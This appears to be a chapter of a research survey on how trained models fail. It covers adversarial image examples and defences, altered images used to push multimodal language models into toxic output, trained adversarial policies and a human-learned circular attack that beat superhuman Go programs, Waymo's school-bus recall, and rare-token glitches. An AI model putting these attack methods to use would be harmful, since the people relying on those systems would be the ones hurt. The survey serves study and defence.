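In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suggested that altering a dog photograph until a network labels it "cat" might add a faint trace of a cat's visible features, from which a new network could learn. Using only ten robust features, a simple model trained on the photographs with random labels reached 23.5% accuracy, well above chance. On the photographs with the fixed shift, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The objection therefore weakens the random-label version of the experiment but not the fixed-shift version.

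Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new labels pass on information about the first network because that network assigned them. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified, and gave them its wrong labels without altering the images. A second network trained on these errors correctly classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs. In another test, a network learned to read digits with 91% accuracy from pictures of clothes that a digit-reading network had labelled as digits.

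In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, agree that information passes between the networks. They reply that it must consist of features that work on ordinary photographs, or the second network would fail on them. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. Another network could learn from this mistake that green suggests a frog, which is often true.

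*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such information. Nakkiran searched for changes that would mislead one network while leaving ten similar networks' answers correct. The changes misled the target network 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made in the standard way. A network trained on these examples, with a fixed shift of labels, classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. A classifier had assigned these labels too, so the result also counts against the idea that any labels from a trained network are enough to teach another.

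With standard changes of the same maximum size, Nakkiran's new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible shapes than from the hidden patterns. How strongly a network uses non-robust features depends on how the researchers alter the images.

Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task with no faint patterns to exploit. The images were almost entirely black or white, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

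Engstrom and colleagues accept this result and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Later work has kept both explanations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs". *Natural Jammers* (2026) adds that non-robust features can also cause errors on unaltered photographs. It identifies ordinary test images on which networks trained to resist adversarial changes do better than standard networks.

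### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for patterns that people cannot interpret without adding anything to the image. They removed pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, and replaced the removed pixels with a neutral value. The result was a small set of pixels *S* that met the condition

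*f*_c(*x*_S) ≥ τ,

where *f*_c is the network's confidence in the label and τ is a threshold such as 99%.

Carter and colleagues applied this to three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, keeping 5% of the pixels in each photograph, or about 51 of 1,024. One network correctly classified 95.2% of whole photographs and 94.8% of these fragments. Four people who tried to classify such fragments were right 19.2% of the time. The network's accuracy fell to about 10% when the same number of pixels was chosen at random, so its accuracy on the fragments depended on which pixels were kept.

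The researchers call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network assigns a label with high confidence based on pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough to produce the label often lay near the edge of the picture. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. One of the CIFAR-10 networks had the same fault even though it had been trained to resist adversarial changes.

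The fragments show which pixels are enough for an answer, but the network may use others when it has the whole picture. A photograph may contain many sufficient fragments, including some that show the object clearly. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on fragments alone. These networks classified fragments of test photographs about as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole ones, which the researchers took as evidence that the patterns are real regularities in the data.

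That evidence has a weakness similar to the one Wallace pointed out. A network with access to the whole photograph chose which pixels to keep, so their positions could reveal its answer. Other networks also did poorly on fragments chosen for one network. A second copy, differing only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a sign of underspecification.

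Overinterpretation also affects how people should judge explanations. If a network relies on scattered pixels, a faithful heatmap will look like nonsense, so one that neatly outlines the object is misleading. Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude that no explanation of a network's answers can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network depends on non-robust features. Developers would therefore have to change the training, not just the method of explanation.

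### Whether the patterns are errors or real features

A network is not obviously wrong to use a pattern that people cannot see if the pattern predicts the label. Buckner compares this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which Goodman defined as green before some future date or blue after it. The same observations fit both descriptions, yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had shaped people to notice useful similarities such as greenness. Neural networks have no such history, so they may learn regularities that people would never consider. Buckner argues that some of these could be good subjects for science.

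Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, and plumage that looks dull to a person may have a vivid pattern to another bird. The pattern is real although people cannot see it. Buckner speculates that networks may predict the shapes of proteins so well because they too detect complex patterns that people cannot see.

Other patterns are produced by the way an instrument processes its input, and are neither real features of the object nor random noise. Buckner calls these artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is evidence of a bright light nearby, but no object in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The jagged shapes Buckner saw predicted the forest perfectly but were not part of it.

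Successful prediction therefore does not show whether a pattern is an artefact. Buckner proposes classifying non-robust features by type and finding out which network designs produce each type. If very different methods detect the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Buckner also suggests changing the pattern to see whether anything else changes with it. For example, treating the migraine would have removed the jagged shapes without changing the forest.

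By these standards, the relabelling experiment leaves the question open. Patterns that carry over between several types of network are unlikely to be artefacts of a single design, but the networks had much in common. Ilyas and colleagues also tested on photographs from the same collections they had used for training. A shortcut, such as a hospital's tint on tissue slides, would also pass that kind of test, so a faint pattern that predicts cancer could be either a shortcut or a sign of disease that doctors have missed.

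### How well current models resist

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter each training image in the most damaging way they can find and train the network to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, they choose the weights θ to minimise the average of

max_δ *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*),

where *L* is the error, *y* is the correct label and δ is any change within a set limit. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead barely helped, as the linear account predicts.

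Progress on photographs has been slower. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended classifiers with an undefended reference model. It measures their resistance with AutoAttack, a standard set of programs that search for damaging changes. The table gives the defended classifiers' range of accuracy, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Defended, altered images | Defended, ordinary images | Undefended, ordinary images |
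|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 27–64% | 82–94% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 26–64% | 50–84% | 93.6% |

Even the most resistant classifiers were thus wrong about more than a third of the altered images. Defended classifiers were also less accurate on unaltered images, by at least five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nearly ten on ImageNet. Some of that gap could arise because the reference model has a better design, but *VanillaBench* also compares networks of the same design and still finds a substantial gap. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports similar figures. One of the better classifiers it lists correctly classified 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 53.1% of altered ones.

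Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that adversarial training will lower accuracy on ordinary images, because it stops a network from relying on faint patterns that help classify them. They note that this loss is not inevitable, since some tasks have a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule that ordinary training fails to find.

Larger networks and more data improve accuracy on altered images, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching people on altered CIFAR-10 images with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips. A perfect score is not a sensible target, because the paper also found that roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels, so people scored only about 90%.

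These tests cover only small changes spread across the whole picture. An attacker may instead make a conspicuous change to one part of it. Buckner describes an experiment in which a researcher wore glasses with a printed pattern, and a face-recognition network identified her as a male colleague 88% of the time. A classifier that resists faint changes may still be vulnerable to such glasses.

Multimodal models accept images together with text, so attackers can also use altered images to change what a model writes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) paired altered pictures with about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text. Adversarially trained versions produced less toxic text than the baseline models at every level of alteration, the largest of which could change a pixel by half the full brightness range. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness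 of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an altered image inside a document can change a model's written answer. It also reports that researchers do not yet have an established set of defences for multimodal systems, or a settled way to measure resistance when both the image and the text have been altered.

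## Superhuman Go programs that lose to one unusual formation

The board game Go is a good test of whether such failures disappear once a system is good enough at its task. The classifiers misled by altered images are far from perfect, but the best Go programs play much better than any person and have trained against opponents that were trying to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though novices could beat the winning program.

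### The rules and how KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones there have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

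A group of stones can form a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. The rules treat this circular group like any other, but it is rare in ordinary play.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and programmers call each of these steps a visit. When it is KataGo's turn in position *x*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

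V(*c*) + α × π(*c*) × √(S(*x*) − 1) / (1 + S(*c*)).

V(*c*) is the network's average estimate for the positions explored so far after move *c*, and π(*c*) is the probability it gave that move. S counts the positions explored from *x* or *c* onwards, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has explored less. Suppose α is 1 and S(*x*) is 101, so the square root is 10. A move with an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 49 explored positions scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.7. A move with an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.1 and one explored position scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 1.0, so the search explores it next.

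More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it played like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it played better than any person. With 512 visits, its estimated rating was over 600 points above that of the top human player, which implies that it would win about 97% of games against that player. But the search relies on the same network for its estimates. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe throughout a line of play, the search will expose the error only if it follows that line nearly to the capture.

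KataGo learned from about 57 million games, almost all against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves its search had chosen. Formations that neither side tended to create were therefore scarce in its training data.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacking program learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong player, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

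Their first attacking program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, and then passed as well. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 of the next test games. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in positions where any move loses stones and passing is correct, and another attacking program learned to create those positions.

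The researchers then trained another program against the patched KataGo, and this program found the circular attack. The attack also worked against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, extra search is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacking program used 600 visits per move. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a chip often used for machine learning, which is about 14% of the computing time the researchers estimate was used to train KataGo.

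The attacking program is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beat KataGo by learning to exploit a specific fault rather than by playing better Go.

### How KataGo loses the circular group

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move:

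1. The attacking program opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90%.
2. At move 20, the attacking program began to build a small group that appeared to be dead, meaning that it could not escape capture.
3. KataGo's stones surrounded this group. From move 74, the attacking program slowly surrounded those stones in turn, and over more than a hundred moves they formed a loop cut off from KataGo's other groups.
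4. At move 189, the attacking program closed the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin.
5. KataGo could no longer save the loop, and lost the game.

According to the expert, someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

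The expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method by studying the attacking program's games, then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else, the strongest available on the public server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The method also worked on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, which normally defeats top professionals, and other people have used circular attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. The human wins are better evidence of a shared weakness because they show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access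 to the network.

### What is known about the cause

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network counts a circular group's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. To judge a long group, the network has to pass information along the stones from layer to layer. In a loop, that information could return to its starting point and be added again, so a group with three liberties might appear to have six or nine. This would explain why KataGo treats such groups as very safe, but it remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why the network would miscount when a separate routine already gives it information about liberty counts.

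Wang and colleagues looked for the fault in KataGo's activations. They compared positions containing a circular group with copies in which they had recoloured or moved one or two stones to break the circle. The change did not affect which groups were safe, which move was best or who was ahead. Yet in two of the three pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the circle itself matters, because little else had changed.

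At each layer, the network computes 256 channels, which are grids of activations with one number for each point on the board. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the circular and broken positions. They differed less when the circular group was safe anyway. These channels did not stand out in a control pair, where the circle was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on circular positions.

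The analysis shows where the network responds to a circle, but not how it goes wrong. The retrained version began to differ noticeably from the original several layers earlier, so layer 26 may only pass on an existing error. The researchers also did not alter the activations in these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement would change, so a channel that registered a circle but had no part in the mistake could have produced the same results.

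### Repairs that stopped only the known attacks

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023, the original attacking program won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further against the repaired versions, and it started winning again with a slightly different circular attack.

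In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated this with later versions. Wu added positions from their attacks to the training games in February 2024. By May, the circular attack that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 3%. But the researchers soon trained another circular attack that worked. The table shows how often the new attacking programs won.

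| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Won by a new attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The figures show that more than a year of training on circular positions did not remove the fault. Their rise does not mean that the repairs made KataGo easier to beat, because the attacking programs had trained in different ways and for different lengths of time. The last attack took only 293 further chip-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's own training had used by then.

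The new attacks differed mainly in the size, shape and position of the circular group and of the stones inside it. A person who can defend against one can defend against them all, usually by capturing the stones inside the loop before losing the loop. Training KataGo on some circular groups did not reliably help it defend others.

Tseng and colleagues found a different attack, which won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This let the attacking program rescue a dead group. The attack became much less effective when KataGo searched further.

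Wu may have used too few examples, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacking program and then trained a new attacking program against the result. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacking program. This training gave partial protection. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attacking programs, but it lost 42% of its games to the newest one at 65,536 visits. A separate attacking program, which had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

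### Changing the design of the network

If the fault comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a different kind of network might not have it. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two parts of the board. It won two of three games against professionals. A new attacking program still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a circular attack.

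On a small 11-by-11 board, the researchers set up a position that black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer program gave white a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the circle, the figure fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

The result shows that the fault can occur without convolution, although a deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, which all these programs share. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spot and never exploits it, so training does not correct it.

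In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness to circular groups in a convolutional network trained on a million human games, without self-play. Using 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, they put the probability of a successful attack at 70% for this network and 24% for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Circular groups are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples may matter more than self-play. The mixed design looks promising, but the repaired versions of KataGo also did well against known attacks before losing to new ones.

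### Repairing a fault without knowing its cause

Wu has completely fixed another weakness of Go networks, which often misjudge ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome may depend on a stone on the far side. Wu wrote a routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network as an input. This was possible because people knew exactly what the network was getting wrong and could calculate the right answer.

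For circular groups, Wu instead added example positions and relied on training to find a better rule. This is another case of underspecification, because a network can fit those positions either by judging all circular groups correctly or by recognising only the shapes in the examples. Researchers could only tell which it had learned by searching for a new attack on the repaired program.

Training on examples might still work with enough of them. Wang and colleagues found that the May 2023 version took much more compute to attack than the original, and they thought that far more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical. They roughly estimated that the attacker would need about 10,000 more chip-days of training to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits. The attack on the May 2024 version reached a 75% win rate after a total of only 3,671 chip-days, although that version used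 a different network design.

The main obstacle is the computing power needed to find attacks to train on. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to train the attacking programs as to train KataGo to resist them. They propose looking for ways to find varied attacks with less computation, and for training methods that would discover strategies like the circular attack without a separate search. A better understanding of why KataGo misjudges some formations could also reduce the computation needed, by helping researchers predict which others it still misjudges.

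## Driverless cars that passed stopped school buses

A fault in Waymo's driverless taxis came to light in ordinary traffic, whereas researchers had to train an attacking program to expose the weakness in KataGo. In autumn 2025 the cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every American state forbids this, and a stopped bus warns other drivers with flashing red lights and a swing-out stop sign. These stops make up a tiny part of a car's mileage, but they happen every school day, often on the same streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, told the regulator what had caused the fault and repaired its software, but further incidents followed.

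### From one incident to a recall

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached from a side street to the right of the bus and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

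The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 5 November Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that they knew of 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses carried students, and Waymo refused.

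On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 copies of its driving system. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company installed the repair gradually between 5 and 17 November. Some or all of the five later violations could therefore have involved cars that still had the old software. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, the district's police chief described an incident on 1 December. That incident is stronger evidence of a remaining problem, because every car had the update by then.

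### How a new prediction method set off an old feature

Waymo's explanation in the recall report has four steps:

1. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", among them public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
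3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The first event that Waymo traced to this fault took place on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded. The car in Atlanta stopped first, and the recall report does not include a city, so these may have been two separate events.

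An example with invented numbers shows how changing one component can have this effect. Suppose the feature makes a car move on whenever the software estimates a probability above 50% that a priority vehicle is trying to get past. The old prediction method never gives a stopped school bus more than 30%, so the feature never operates there. The new method is better overall, misjudging 3% of vehicles instead of 4%, but it occasionally gives a stopped school bus 60%, and the car drives off. Stopped school buses are so rare that these errors barely affect the overall error rate, so the developers see only an improvement.

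While the old predictions were in use, ordinary driving could not have exposed the conflict between waiting for a school bus and clearing the way, because the software would have driven the same whichever it ranked higher. This underspecification limits what a long driving record can show. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles with earlier software. At two million miles a week, the August release had covered only about 14 million miles between mid-September and the start of the repair.

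The repair stops the software from ranking the need to clear the way above the need to wait for a school bus. This is more direct than adding examples and hoping that training finds a better rule, as KataGo's creator did for circular groups. But the recall report does not state whether Waymo also corrected the predictions. If it did not, the same errors could still affect other features that use them.

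### Which parts came from training

The recall report also does not specify which of these components Waymo's engineers wrote and which came from training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published the same month, describes a large learned model with three main parts. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare or complicated scenes. The third uses their results to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible paths for the car. The new prediction method was therefore very probably learned. The priority-vehicle feature could be a written rule, a learned tendency or a mixture.

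The parts of Waymo's software exchange some readable data, such as a list of nearby objects. The rest is embeddings, which are lists of activations with no obvious meaning. An engineer could check whether the software had registered a school bus, but could not simply read off everything that influenced the car's path. Waymo can also train the parts together, and then a change to one may alter what the others learn.

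Waymo rejects the idea of a single "black box" that turns camera images into steering commands. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Traffic laws require cars to stop for school buses, so such a layer should have kept the cars waiting. Waymo has not publicly explained why it didn't. The layer may not have covered school buses in 2025, or it may have relied on the same mistaken predictions, since it uses signals from the learned model.

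On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for more detail in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested video of each incident next to the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted, with a brief explanation of each decision. If the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from these, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced it.

Such records could show that the software predicted a bus would move, but not why. A learned predictor might have responded to the bus's position, its lights or the traffic behind it. Waymo could test its causal account by replaying a recorded incident in its simulator with the old prediction method restored, or with the priority-vehicle feature switched off. If the account is right, the simulated car should stay where it is. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the repair but does not describe such a test.

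### Incidents that the explanation does not fit

Waymo's account explains why the problem seemed to appear suddenly in September, and why cars that had stopped for a bus started again too early. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed or stopped. The recall report covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping", so its explanation does not apply to cars that made no attempt to yield. The district's transport director also told School Transportation News that some of the cars had not stopped.

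Some of the violations may also have had other causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the difference does not prove that the other seven had another cause. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the new prediction method cannot have caused them.

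Waymo had at first explained the Atlanta incident differently. It told Reuters, in a statement quoted by The Autopian, that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. That would be a failure to detect the signals rather than an error about blocking the bus. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven of the Austin district's buses. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, the company later told the press that it had collected data there on "various light patterns and conditions". These data would be of little use if the only fault was in how the software ranked its aims.

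Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suspect a broader cause. They suggest that Waymo had moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Cummings sees "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Koopman presents his version as speculation. The recall report confirms that Waymo changed one component, but it doesn't confirm a change to the whole design.

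### A wrong answer from a remote worker

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m., a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms was picking up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

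Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it also passed, bringing the total to six vehicles. No crash occurred.

Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The company says the workers advise the cars but do not control them. Here the advice was apparently enough to make the car go, even though its cameras faced a bus with its signals on. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reports that all of them claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice.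 The office thinks this incident casts doubt on that claim.

The question is unusually clear evidence about the software because it is in plain English. It shows that the software had identified a possible school bus and was waiting for confirmation, but not why the lights and stop arms had not been enough for the software to confirm this. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. Without the record of the exchange, the incident might have looked like another case of the fault in the recall report.

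From a camera on the bus, failures with different causes can look identical:

| Possible cause | Source of the account | Would the new ranking prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software concludes that the car is blocking a priority vehicle | Waymo, in the recall report | Yes |
| The car does not detect the lights or stop sign | Waymo's first account of the Atlanta incident | No |
| A remote worker wrongly reports that the signals are off | NTSB | No |

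Violations could therefore continue even if Waymo diagnosed the fault correctly and fixed it completely. A fall in violations would not confirm the diagnosis, because the November update also changed other parts of how the cars behave around school buses.

### Incidents after the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess whether Waymo's recall repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query could lead to another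 recall, but it is not a finding that the first one failed.

NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, which makes "most" hard to interpret. Waymo completed the repair after the August release had been in wide use for about nine weeks, and the query came nearly a year later. If there had been two incidents a week for those nine weeks and one a week for 40 school weeks afterwards, 18 would have happened before the repair and 40 after it. In that case, 69% would have come after the repair even though it had halved the rate.

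Austin's figures are consistent with a partial improvement. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and about 0.6 a week from then to mid-January, as the total rose from 19 to 24. The winter holidays account for some of the decrease.

In response to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If so, that is encouraging, particularly in a district with a camera on every bus. But some incidents, including the first event in Waymo's recall report, did not result in citations, and the period since March includes the summer holidays.

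The company also points to its general safety record, reporting in December 2025 a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives reductions of 82% to 92% for three categories of crash, over more than 170 million driverless miles. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind the recall. In January 2026, however, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

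A good crash record is weak evidence that a car drives safely around school buses, because even dangerous driving around them rarely kills anyone. The Verge cites an NHTSA figure of 61 deaths from illegal passing between 2000 and 2023, or about 2.5 a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, which makes about one death per 1.2 trillion miles. Even if Waymo's cars caused such deaths at a hundred times that rate, the chance of one in 170 million miles would be only about 1.4%.

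Violations are a better measure, but Waymo and its critics disagree about how the cars compare with people. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman compares Austin's 24 violations with a local fleet of about 200 cars, a rate of 12%, and estimates the rate for human drivers at about 1%. Comparing violations per car is unfair to Waymo, because NHTSA's figures imply that each robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a typical private car. The gap per mile would be about threefold. Most of the 24 violations came before the repair was complete, so they do not refute Waymo's claim about the updated software.

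*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in late November 2026 because they did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Three months earlier, Waymo had given police hand signals as an example of a scene that its Gemini-trained model helps the car understand. The recall's resemblance to the school bus incidents does not establish a common cause, since even those incidents probably did not all have the same cause.

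## Language models given rare tokens and very easy questions

The school bus violations probably had several causes, and outsiders could not inspect Waymo's software to tell them apart. Researchers understand much better why some language models could not repeat certain short strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Training had barely changed the numbers that represent those strings. Current models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. A benchmark published in November 2026 measures how often they do, but it provides much weaker evidence about the cause than researchers have for the repetition fault.

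### How a model represents text

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, used a list of 50,257 tokens. Developers usually build the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent neighbours, "th" becomes a token, and a later round may join "th" and "e" into "the". This repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

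The network receives a list of numbers, called a vector, in place of each token. These input vectors are weights, so training adjusts them. But the error on a batch of text does not depend on the vectors of tokens missing from that batch. If a token never appears in the training text, training never adjusts its input vector to reduce the error. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If it shrinks an unused vector by 0.001% a step, 0.7% of the vector's original length remains after 500,000 steps.

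Each token also has an output vector. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activations *h* by the numbers in each output vector u_i and adds up the products to get a score, *h*·u_i. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

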